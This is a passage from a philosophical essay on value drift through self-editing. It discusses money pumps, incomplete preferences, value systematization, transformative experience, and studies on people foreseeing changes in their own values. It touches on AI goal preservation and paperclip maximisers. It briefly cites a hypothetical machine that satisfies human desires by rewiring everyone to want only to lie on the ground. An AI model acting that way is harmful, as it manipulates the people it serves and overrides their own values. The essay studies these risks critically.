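The usual argument for accepting such axioms is that people who violate them can lose money by their own choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 considering three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs her only $500 each time. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

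She has A. The dean offers to swap it for C for $1, and she accepts. He then offers to swap C for B and B for A, at $1 each, and she accepts both. She now has the job she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades, a scheme philosophers call a money pump. (Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a trade.)

Reversing any one of her three preferences makes them consistent. If she decides that rank matters more than $1,000, she prefers A to B to C and keeps the full professorship. If she reverses her preference between A and B, she ranks the associate professorship first, and if she reverses the one between B and C, she ranks the assistant professorship first. All three orders are consistent, so the axioms don't determine which preference she should reverse, even though each order gives her a different career.

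The choice of which preferences to give up can matter a great deal. Quinn's self-torturer could break his circle by deciding that the money isn't worth any increase in the current beyond setting 14, and stopping there. But he could also keep all his weekly preferences and give up his preference for low settings over much higher ones, which would make him perfectly consistent, with 1,000 as his favourite setting.

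Foresight would save the academic from the dean's first scheme. She would see that if she accepted B in the second trade, she would go on to pay to get A back. She prefers C to A, so she would stop after the first trade, having paid $1 for a job she wanted more. Gustafsson accepts this, and describes a different scheme that works even if she has foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $1. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. She reasons backwards. At the last offer, she would take C rather than keep A. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her first choice is then between A for $1 and B. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a job she could have kept for free.

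Gustafsson's claim is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet such a dean. But that likelihood matters to someone deciding whether to edit her mind, because cyclic preferences do her no harm if nobody exploits them, while the wrong fix could make her lose something she cares about. According to the case for goal preservation, an agent that is already consistent has a reason to guard its values, but it may have lost some of them in becoming consistent.

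### Consistent without being simple

Nothing so far requires the cured agent to have few values. Suppose someone has ten free hours a week, and each hour yields either 1 unit of friendship or 1.2 units of knowledge. One agent scores a week by adding the two together. Each hour it takes from its friends and gives to study raises the total by 0.2, so it spends all ten on study and ends up with 12 units of knowledge and no friendship. Another agent multiplies the two. If it spends x hours with friends, its score is

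x × 1.2 × (10 − x),

which is greatest when x is 5. It ends up with 5 units of friendship and 6 of knowledge.

Both agents are perfectly rational. The first loses its friendships because it adds the two goods together, so a unit of knowledge makes up for a unit of friendship however little friendship is left. The second multiplies them, so an extra unit of the scarcer good adds more utility. If an hour of study yielded only 0.9 units of knowledge, the first agent would spend all ten hours with friends, while the second would still spend five hours on each. A utility function could also contain hundreds of goods, with a different rule for every combination.

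The axioms may rule out even less than this suggests. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected-utility theory can describe any behaviour if the outcomes include the whole history of what the agent did. For example, the academic who went round in a circle may like days on which she changes jobs three times. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. His money pump then works, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the four axioms do not contain that judgement.

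### What else might simplify a person

So if people tend to become simpler as they become more rational, the cause must lie in how they become more rational. The debate includes four suggestions about what that cause is. A pluralist, someone who wants several things for their own sake and sees no need to reduce them to one, can respond to each.

Kruel thought that learning to reason was enough to change a person's goals. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he argued that people take up rationality as a tool for getting what they want and end up learning from it what they ought to want. Besides his hunter-gatherer, he gave the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting then earns more whatever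 the other player does. Kruel imagined an agent that tended to cooperate until it learned game theory, and then defected for the greater payoff. He asked whether the theory had helped the agent reach its goal or had replaced one of its goals with another.

One commenter answered that an agent like this has only confused itself. Learning game theory should change its mind only if it reveals a better way to get what it already wants. If a player cares about the other's money as much as his own, cooperating is worth 6 to him and defecting 5 when the other cooperates, and cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2 when the other defects, so under game theory he should cooperate. A second commenter added that if the agent finds itself no better off after defecting, it can go back to cooperating.

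Both replies are right about game theory, but Kruel was asking what happens to people who learn it. Textbook tables usually list only each player's own winnings. A student who practises on enough of them might start to treat his own winnings as all he wants, and once he cared only about those, he would see no reason to go back. Someone on the way to becoming perfectly rational could make this mistake, even though a perfectly rational agent would not.

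*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a more general process. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as examples or special cases of simpler values with a wider scope, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. In Ngo's clearest human example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and start to lie when lying is useful.

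Ngo thought that the desire for simplicity competes with conservatism, the wish to keep existing values. He also described how an agent that has brought all but one of its values under a single principle might discard the last one, because keeping it would make its values far more complicated. The woman did something close to this when she dropped whichever aim was weaker.

His main subject was AI, and he agreed that the idea was very speculative. He also doubted that it would lead to anything like a paperclip maximiser. The agent's earlier stages would find such a goal alien, and if they were anywhere near as conservative as humans, they would be reluctant to change so much. And in a mind that thinks about the world at many scales, "maximise power" or even "maximise human flourishing" might be about as simple as a goal about tiny pieces of matter.

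One commenter did not see why an agent would systematise its values at all. They argued that if it wants X, Y and Z for their own sake, a simpler value W that summarises them is useful for quick decisions, but the agent should keep checking that W still delivers X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that unsystematised values often don't determine what to do. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one but would not push a man in front of it, even though they see no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands. He expected a capable mind to notice and correct this inconsistency.

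But an agent can correct it without simplifying it. Another commenter suggested adding exceptions, so that one rule beats another in some situations but not others. Expert chess players' rules develop this way, becoming more detailed and gaining exceptions as the players improve. This position seems stronger, because Ngo's argument gives an agent a reason to want definite answers, which a long list of exceptions can provide as well as a short principle can.

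Even so, people may simplify themselves by accident. The commenter who defended X, Y and Z thought that an ideal agent would never confuse a summary with the values it stands for, but that humans do. Someone who spends years reasoning about whole populations may gradually come to care about the population and forget that she began with her friends. She may also be unable to check her original values one by one. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on how minds hold values, argues that a human value runs through the rest of the mind and is not a single concept, plan or piece of brain. Someone may feel a moment of warmth on meeting an old friend and yet have lost everything that used to draw the two of them together. If values are spread out in this way, keeping a list of them would not be enough to preserve them.

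Scott Alexander, who told the story of Murder-Gandhi, has suggested that a good summary can also go wrong because measures that agree in ordinary cases can disagree at the extremes. Suppose that one of the agents with ten free hours has always spent between four and six hours a week with friends and the rest on study. Her weeks have scored between 10.8 and 11.2 by addition and between 28.8 and 30 by multiplication. They have been about equally good by either measure, so she can hardly tell from memory which one describes what she wants. But a week of only study scores 12 by addition, the highest possible, and 0 by multiplication.

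Greater ability makes the choice of measure matter more. If she edits herself so that an hour of study yields 12 units of knowledge, the adder gets 120 units and still has no friends, while the multiplier gets 60 and keeps its 5 units of friendship. A pluralist can accept this and conclude that she should maximise neither measure. She can keep to the range in which they agree, or insist on a minimum of each good. But she has to know which goods need a minimum, and she may never have thought about a good she has always had.

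The last suggestion concerns where systematisation might lead. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith writes that the paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare. Both want to fill the universe with one kind of thing. In theory, a utilitarian with enough power would have reason to take human bodies apart and use the atoms for whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. People do argue themselves into utilitarianism, so some real people hold a position that resembles the paperclip maximiser's, though the utilitarian's single goal is still one that humans recognise.

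Carlsmith's own answer is pluralist. He thinks that decent people are also "nice", meaning that they give some weight to what others want simply because the others want it. He imagines a community of law-abiding, friendly people who are odd only in spending their own money on making paperclips, which they keep in their back gardens. A liberal neighbour might think this a waste but would let them do it, just as he would let someone collect stamps. Carlsmith wants respect for other people's lives, property and choices to be one value among several. He does not think that anyone should simply adopt the preferences of others, because some people are sadists.

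An agent can include respect for other people's choices in its utility function, so perfect rationality does not threaten that respect. Systematisation might threaten it, if the agent comes to see respecting people's choices as a rough rule for increasing welfare. A utilitarian has a reason to break such a rule whenever he is sure he knows better.

### Whether preferences must be complete

The agents who added and multiplied could always say how much knowledge would make up for a given loss of friendship. Completeness requires this, and the economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If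 she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Writers on AI, including Omohundro, had often claimed that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. The complete class theorem covers strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

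A money pump might do what the theorems do not. A woman who owns the egg could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her a dollar. She can avoid the loss by keeping the album, which her preferences also allow. Gustafsson constructed a series of offers that catches a cautious agent. In a version with the egg and the album, a dealer first asks for $1 to leave her alone with her egg. If she refuses, he will ask for $2. If she refuses again, he will offer the album for the egg, and after that the album for the egg plus $1. If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free.

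She might accept or refuse the last offer, so she could end up with the album and a dollar less. She would accept the plain swap at the third offer to rule that out. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between the egg for $2 and the album, and she might choose either. She pays $1 at the beginning to avoid any chance of paying $2.

Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the plain swap, she will not pay an extra dollar for the same album, and after refusing to pay $1 for the egg, she will not pay $2. Under this policy, she can safely refuse every offer. He argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what choices are coming.

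Gustafsson rules this out on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so an option she turned down earlier no longer matters. This principle is the main point of disagreement, but the two also have different aims. Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, and Thornley about how advanced artificial agents will behave. Even if Gustafsson is right that Thornley's policy is irrational, an agent could follow it and never lose money.

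Readers disagreed about whether this mattered. One thought completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem very stupid. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that a rule similar to Thornley's keeps agents with incomplete preferences from choosing a plan that is worse than another they could have followed, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

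He also considered whether such an agent would gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences as it made more choices. He compared it to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay. He proved that however many unforeseen choices the agent faces, some sets of options remain unranked.

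*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sided with Thornley and Petersen, and concluded that rational agents need not be expected-utility maximisers. Others have found new difficulties for incomplete preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle, seemingly hard to deny, that nobody should prefer a gamble to a sure thing unless at least one of the gamble's possible results is better. Suppose someone cannot rank friendship against knowledge, and judges gambles by the average amount of each. She would prefer a coin toss between 10 units of friendship and 10 of knowledge to a certain 4 of each, because the toss gives her 5 of each on average. But she prefers neither result of the toss to the certain 4 of each, since each result gives her more of one good and none of the other. The paper shows that incomplete preferences, Independence and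 this principle conflict, and explores giving up Independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead argues for completeness.

More recent work has focused less on whether gaps are allowed than on how to choose when preferences have them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. That box offers the same chances of egg and album as the other, plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, the first box's contents are not better than the second's, because adding a dollar to the egg or the album does not make it better than the other. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the box with the dollar.

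*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that gaps in preferences may be easy to miss. People who collect data on human preferences usually make their subjects choose one of two options, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two, so the answers look complete even if the preferences are not. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), which calls completeness highly artificial, uses a family of utility functions instead of one to represent an agent with such gaps.

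In the simplest version of that idea, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher. The woman who edits her own mind could have one function for friendship and another for knowledge. If an edit made her a better scholar and a worse friend, the two functions would rank it in opposite ways, so she would have no preference between accepting and refusing it. What happened to her friendships would then depend on what she did when she had no preference.

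Thornley discusses a stricter policy, which he credits to John Wentworth, of exchanging what you have only for something you strictly prefer. An agent that follows it will not swap the egg for the album even if it knows that it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. That drawback may be worth accepting for someone choosing among edits to her own mind, because the policy would make her refuse the edit that made her lose friends. But Gustafsson's and Thornley's cases all assume that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. If some other edit removed her function for friendship without her realising, she could follow the policy from then on and still accept the next edit that made her a worse friend.

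## Whether people would notice what they lose

If an edit quietly removed the woman's concern for her friends, it would go uncorrected only if she failed to appreciate what had happened. The third premise is that she would fail to appreciate it, which could happen in three ways.

A person who edits herself may not foresee what she will lose. Suppose she turns down her tendency to worry, which has been keeping her awake for two hours a night. She did not know that worry also made her check on the old man next door, and after the edit she stops visiting him.

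She may not feel the loss afterwards, because the edit has removed the capacity she would have felt it with. If she deletes her response to music so that she can work in noisy cafés, she may later be bored at a concert, as she might be by a speech in a language she doesn't know, but she won't miss what she used to hear.

She may also know exactly what she has lost and not mind. She finds an old letter in which she promised to drop everything if a certain friend ever fell ill. She remembers writing it and believes she meant it, but the promise now moves her about as little as her childhood passion for collecting stickers. This is an unregretted loss. Murder-Gandhi is in the same position after 50 pills, since he knows to the percentage point how much of his reluctance to kill he has sold.

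Foreseeing a loss could stop her from making an edit. If she didn't foresee it but felt and regretted it the next morning, she could undo the edit, provided that edits are reversible, and the drift would go no further. So a loss that lasts is usually one she doesn't feel or doesn't regret, whether or not she foresaw it.

### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Some losses may be impossible to foresee. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent, and it gives you immortal strength, speed and new senses. Modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals. All your friends have already become vampires. They love their new lives and would never go back, but they say that a mere human cannot understand what it is like.

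People usually make a big decision by imagining what each possible future would be like for them and choosing the one they value most. Paul argues that a human cannot imagine what life as a vampire would be like for her, so she cannot give it a value to compare with that of staying human. Her friends who have become vampires are enthusiastic, but they now have vampires' preferences, so their enthusiasm shows only that the life suits those who are already vampires.

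In a later talk, Paul used the example of the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. Someone who has never tasted one cannot say whether she would prefer it to pineapple, but that choice matters little. Choosing whether to become a vampire matters much more, because becoming one also changes what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes these two effects. A person transforms epistemically when she learns what only the experience could teach her, and personally when her core preferences or goals change. Paul thinks having a first child usually does both, as a cochlear implant may for someone born deaf.

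Paul objects to the obvious reply, which is to look at the statistics. Suppose research showed that nearly everyone who has a child comes to rate parenthood far above their earlier life. A woman who is happily childless and wants to stay so would then seem to have a reason to have a child, because her future self would be so pleased. Paul argues that this reasoning makes her set aside her current preferences in favour of those of someone she might become.

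Paul's answer is to choose based on whether you want to discover who you will become. Krister Bykvist (2015), reviewing *Transformative Experience*, called this surprising and noted that the discovery must be worth having whether the experience turns out good or bad. Paul's answer is not much help to someone trying to protect her values, because a person who valued discovery highly enough could accept almost any edit, including one that made her cruel.

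Paul's argument is much weaker when the change is small. The woman can imagine caring slightly less about variety, because her love of variety already rises and falls from month to month, so she can compare herself with the next stage in the ordinary way. But the first stage still can't imagine the hundredth, even though each stage can imagine the next. Paul stresses that someone who faces a transformative choice knows it is a big one, and a cautious person might refuse the bite for that reason alone. Someone who becomes a vampire by a thousand small edits never gets that warning. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) argues that many real transformations are gradual and cumulative.

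A small edit to the brain could also produce an experience quite unlike any the person had had before, as a first mouthful of durian can. Paul's argument would then apply in full to that single step.

People can also fail to foresee a loss because they assume that good traits come together. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite research in which people associated intelligence with being careful, energetic and socially skilled, and saw it as opposed to dishonesty and apathy. They suggest that people feel warmly about intelligence and so infer that whoever has more of it has more of the other virtues too. They were concerned that people would expect an intelligent machine to be honest or modest. Someone choosing edits to her own mind could make the same mistake. If she expects kindness to come with cleverness, she won't think to check whether an edit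 that made her cleverer also made her less kind.

### When the changed person approves

Paul's vampires are all glad that they changed, and the woman might also be glad after each edit. Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, considers how much such approval should count. In the paper's example, Kelly, an art director, has a procedure that makes her more creative, quicker and more cheerful. It also gives her a personality that she did not expect but likes. Her spouse, Larry, thinks she likes it only because the procedure changed her.

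Varelius defends Kelly by describing Larry's own past. A few years earlier Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and began sleeping eight hours a night. After some months he too had a new personality, which he hadn't expected but was pleased with. Food, exercise and sleep had worked directly on his brain, so he, like Kelly, hadn't reasoned his way to it. Varelius argues that if Larry's approval is his own, so is Kelly's. The main difference is that Larry changed slowly, and Varelius remarks that slow changes can be harder to notice. Larry realised he was no longer the same man only after he had changed.

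This is a persuasive defence of Kelly's freedom, but it doesn't show that she has lost nothing. Varelius counts her as autonomous if nobody else controls her and she understands her situation well enough to choose. She could meet both conditions and still have lost something the old Kelly would have grieved for. Even if every stage in a sequence approved of itself as freely as Larry does, the last could still be a paperclip maximiser.

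In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to distrust some kinds of contentment. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because they shift to fit what a person can have without her deciding that they should. He distinguished them from preferences that change through experience. One way to tell the two apart is to make the missing option available again. A violinist whom an orchestra has rejected may say that she never liked playing in large groups. If she joins happily when a place comes up, her indifference was sour grapes. If she has played in orchestras for years and turns the place down, she has probably learned from experience that she doesn't enjoy it.

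The fable does not quite fit the woman who edits her mind, because she could still have what she no longer wants. Her friends still telephone, but she has lost her taste for their company. The equivalent test would be to restore that taste for a month and then ask whether she wants to keep it. She probably would, but that would show only that both versions of her approve of themselves. A man who had been free of a craving to gamble for a year would probably want to gamble if the craving came back for a month, and few people would conclude that curing him had been a mistake.

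Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extreme case of satisfaction without benefit. If a very powerful machine had the goal of satisfying human desires, its easiest method might be to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Everyone would then have what they wanted, so nobody would complain if surveyed.

### Mill's judge

John Stuart Mill's test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) looks more promising because it relies on people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. Under this test, the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them prefer. A contented pig may think its life is better than that of a discontented Socrates, but it can't compare the two because it has experienced only its own.

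The view that someone who has lived both lives is the better judge of them seems to favour whoever comes last in a sequence of edits. The maximiser at the end remembers being a woman with friends, but the woman has never been a maximiser. By that standard, she should defer to its judgement.

But a person can remember an experience without still being able to feel its appeal. Suppose the woman used to rate an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening of study at 6. An edit reduces her enjoyment of company to a quarter, so she now rates an evening with friends at 2. She has had hundreds of evenings of each kind and can describe them accurately, and she prefers study. She passes the test as usually stated, but she prefers study only because of the edit.

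She could consult her diary, where she recorded the 8 at the time. But if she always trusted her diary over her present feelings, she would also have to trust the entries from her worst winters, when she rated every evening at 1, and conclude that she now overrates her life. She would have to condemn every recovery this way. If she always trusted her present feelings instead, she would approve every loss that left her content. She therefore can't work out from the ratings alone which edit was a cure.

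Mill saw part of the problem. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed", and observed that people who lose it turn to lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy anything else. He doubted that anyone who remained "equally susceptible" to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. On this stricter reading, a judge must still be open to both, so the woman whose enjoyment has fallen to a quarter no longer qualifies as one. Philosophers who define a person's good by what an idealised version of her would advise need a similar condition.

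The stricter test works better for one large change than for a sequence of small ones. If each edit reduces her enjoyment of company by 1%, she is almost as open to company after the edit as before, so she is very nearly a competent judge of that edit. The same is true of each later edit. After she has approved 140 of them, her enjoyment is less than a quarter of what it was.

### What people say they would change

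Psychologists have asked people which of their traits they would be willing to alter, though nobody has offered them a long series of edits to their minds. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people regarded as fundamental to who they were.

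In one study, 357 American university students answered questions online (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014, *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*). Of 19 traits, they rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least important to identity, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most important (Mind Hacks, 2008, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*). Only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the two lowest figures in the study (Carter, 2015, *Putting a Price on Empathy*).

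This counts against the premise, since people seem most protective of the traits they would least want to lose. But the evidence is indirect, because all the imaginary drugs increased a trait. Someone who refuses a pill for kindness may think she is kind enough already, and her refusal doesn't show that she would notice becoming less kind. The students were also much more willing to enhance traits such as concentration. A person editing her mind would therefore probably start with memory, alertness and attention, where she is least cautious, and might not check whether those changes affected her kindness.

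The reluctance was also easy to reduce. When an advertising line presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, interest in enhancing a fundamental trait rose, and the usual preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. Carter points out that the trait in this study was ease in meeting new people, which the students thought less central than kindness, so the same line might not raise interest in a drug that enhances kindness. Even so, hardly anyone would describe an edit to herself as becoming someone else, and the woman could sincerely have described each of her edits as removing something that got in her way.

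People may also object less when the method is familiar. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* summarises an American experiment in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who is offered a programme to increase his empathy, involving a pill in some versions and a video game in others. The summary concludes that the public disapproves of biomedical ways of improving morals but is open to other ways. People might therefore object little to a series of changes made by training or habit, even if it had the same result as a series of pills.

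Resistance to drugs may fade as well. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues told participants that a small minority, about half or a large majority of a group used a treatment, such as a drug for concentration. People usually object more when a healthy person takes such a drug than when a patient does, but this difference shrank when participants were told that use was common. The experiment measured moral approval, which may not predict whether people would use the treatment themselves. Riis and colleagues found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not more willing to take it.

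Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes make someone seem like a different person. In five experiments published in 2014, people treated moral traits as more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. Memory mattered noticeably less, and perception mattered little. In 2015 they reported a survey of 248 relatives of patients with dementia or another degenerative disease. The relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else when the patient's moral character had changed.

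These results suggest that other people would readily notice a loss of kindness, which makes it harder to believe that a whole sequence of changes could pass unnoticed. They are weaker evidence about whether the person herself would notice, since relatives made the judgements in the survey. The relatives had also watched severe illness, and a change in character of one percent a month might be much harder for them to detect.

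### Predicting and remembering change

The best evidence on unforeseen loss comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). In one of its studies, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten basic values, such as success, security and pleasure, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions about their thirties with 40-year-olds' memories of theirs.

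At every age, people expected their values to change less than older people said theirs had. The gap narrowed with age but remained among those over 50. In a larger study, with 7,519 adults, people also expected their personalities to change less than older people reported, and the gap was about the same size at every age.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the finding relied on people's memories of themselves. If the older group exaggerated how much they had changed, the younger group's forecasts might be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly answered this for personality, using a separate survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, roughly a decade apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, so a higher number means less change. The figure was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted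 change.

So people remembered about the right amount of change on average and predicted too little, at least for personality. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different questionnaires and different people. Nobody made a similar check for values. Quoidbach and colleagues also tried to avoid errors of memory by asking 7,130 people about plain facts, such as the name of their best friend and their favourite food. People again expected less change in the next decade than older people reported for the last one.

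Mistaken forecasts also affected what people thought they would pay. In a study with 170 adults, one group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Another group said they would pay only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play the following week.

The findings are mixed evidence for the third premise. People underestimate how much their values will change, which makes unforeseen loss more likely. The woman might dismiss the thought that she will soon care about different things, much as the concertgoers did. But people looking back readily said that they had changed, and they seem to have been about right about how much their personalities had changed. It would be odd if someone noticed ten years of ordinary change but not a hundred deliberate edits.

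People can notice a change, though, without counting it as a loss. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people resist the idea of further change partly because most of them think their personalities are attractive and their values admirable. A person who thinks so at every age could see each earlier version of herself as a stage she has outgrown, and so not regret what she lost. Quoidbach and colleagues did not ask people whether they regretted the values they had left behind.

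### Losing the feeling and keeping the knowledge

A few neurological patients have come closer than anyone else to losing the feeling that goes with a value while keeping their intelligence. They have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps link emotion to choice. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one of them, whom he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a good husband and a successful professional until surgeons removed a tumour from this area. He still did well on intelligence tests afterwards, but he could not keep to a schedule or hold a job. He lost his savings in a bad business venture, and then his marriage ended.

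Damasio's patient knew that he had changed. He said that subjects that once stirred strong feelings in him no longer produced any reaction, and he described his ruin with complete calm. This is a clear case of unregretted loss, because he knew the facts of his former life, could compare it with his present one, and was not troubled by the difference.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested similar patients with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card, but their penalties left players $250 down after every ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card, but their smaller penalties left players $250 up. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while the patients kept returning to the $100 ones. Bechara and colleagues thought the patients lacked the feelings that warn other people off a bad choice. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) found that patients did as well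 as healthy players when the cards were reordered so that the bad decks didn't look good at the start. Part of the patients' difficulty may therefore have been giving up a first impression.

These patients support the idea that a person can lose a feeling, know it and not care. They also weaken the argument for drift, because their blunted emotion went with worse everyday decisions. An agent that wanted to become more capable would have a reason to avoid edits like theirs, and its friends could point to warning signs such as bankruptcy and divorce. But a tumour does crude damage, whereas an edit that removed only one attachment might leave everything else working. Someone who grew richer and calmer as she lost her attachments would show none of the signs that alarmed Elliot's family.

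The evidence comes from a few patients and some questionnaires, and none of these studies followed anyone through a series of self-modifications, so it cannot settle whether people would notice what they lose. It does make it quite likely that people would fail to foresee some losses. There are also examples of people who lost something and did not regret it, but they are rare. The claim that nobody would notice at all is the weakest part of the premise, because people do recognise past changes in themselves, and their families recognise changes in their character.

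### Is reluctance only attachment to the status quo?

People who dislike the thought of losing their present values may simply be attached to whatever values they happen to have. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for this kind of bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, she owes an explanation of why the present amount is the best one. If she has none, we have reason to suspect that she favours it only because it is the present amount.

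The woman would have had trouble with this before she began. She did not want to be less or more loyal to her old friends, but her loyalty depended on who sat near whom at school, and that is very unlikely to have produced exactly the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord explained a stronger version of their test with a chemical that lowers people's intelligence, but it also works for loyalty. Suppose an illness is about to reduce the woman's loyalty by a tenth, and she takes a pill that permanently raises it by just enough to offset the loss. When the illness passes some years later, her loyalty will rise above its original level unless she takes an antidote. If she would not bother to take it, her earlier refusal to become more loyal looks like mere attachment to the old level.

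There are reasonable answers to the test. Bostrom and Ord allowed that a change might carry risks, or that the burden of making it might outweigh the benefit. Someone defending her terminal values can also appeal to goal preservation. A change in either direction may look worse by her current values, even if she isn't mistaken about any fact. But a paperclip maximiser could give the same answer, so goal preservation explains why an agent would keep its values without showing that those values are good.

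The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended attachment to existing things in a way that does not depend on whose values we use to judge them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) explains his view and applies it to changes in human nature. Cohen thought we should be biased in favour of keeping a valuable thing, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used the same material for an even finer statue of Eve. Anyone who agreed to this would be treating the *David* as a mere container for a certain amount of beauty. People also value things because of their own history with them. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress even though she could buy a better one.

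If Cohen is right, the reversal test misses a reason the woman has to keep the loyalty she has, which is that it attaches her to particular people with whom she shares a past. She can have this reason even if she admits that a different amount of loyalty would have been just as good. Cohen also asked readers to imagine a man who replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, piece by piece. Cohen found this ghastly, and took most people's agreement as a sign that everybody is conservative to some degree.

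Pugh and colleagues do not think this is a general case against enhancement. Cohen himself accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement. Some changes also protect what a person already values, as when a husband takes a drug to reduce the envy that is destroying his marriage. And a thing can change a good deal and still be what it is. All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's examples, has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries. Pugh and colleagues see no reason to lament such improvements, though a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be different.

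A person going through a series of small edits might never face a change like the glass tower, because each edit could seem as harmless as new pipes. Cohen's view gives her some protection, since he thought people should regret the value they give up even when they are right to give it up. If she regretted every attachment she removed, she would have some sense of how much she had lost. But she would have to feel that regret before each edit, because the edit removes the attachment that causes it.

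## How coherent extrapolated volition would treat the sequence

The woman who edits her own mind learns what an edit does only by making it. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would instead edit models of people, leaving the people themselves unchanged. She would keep her friends throughout, and a bad sequence could harm her only if the AI acted on the wishes it predicted she would have at the later stages.

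Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

In this case, the Fred who knows more is almost the same as the real Fred. But to work out what Fred would want from a superintelligence, the AI has to model a late stage in a sequence, a Fred with years of education, new skills and perhaps a better brain.

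### The clauses of the definition

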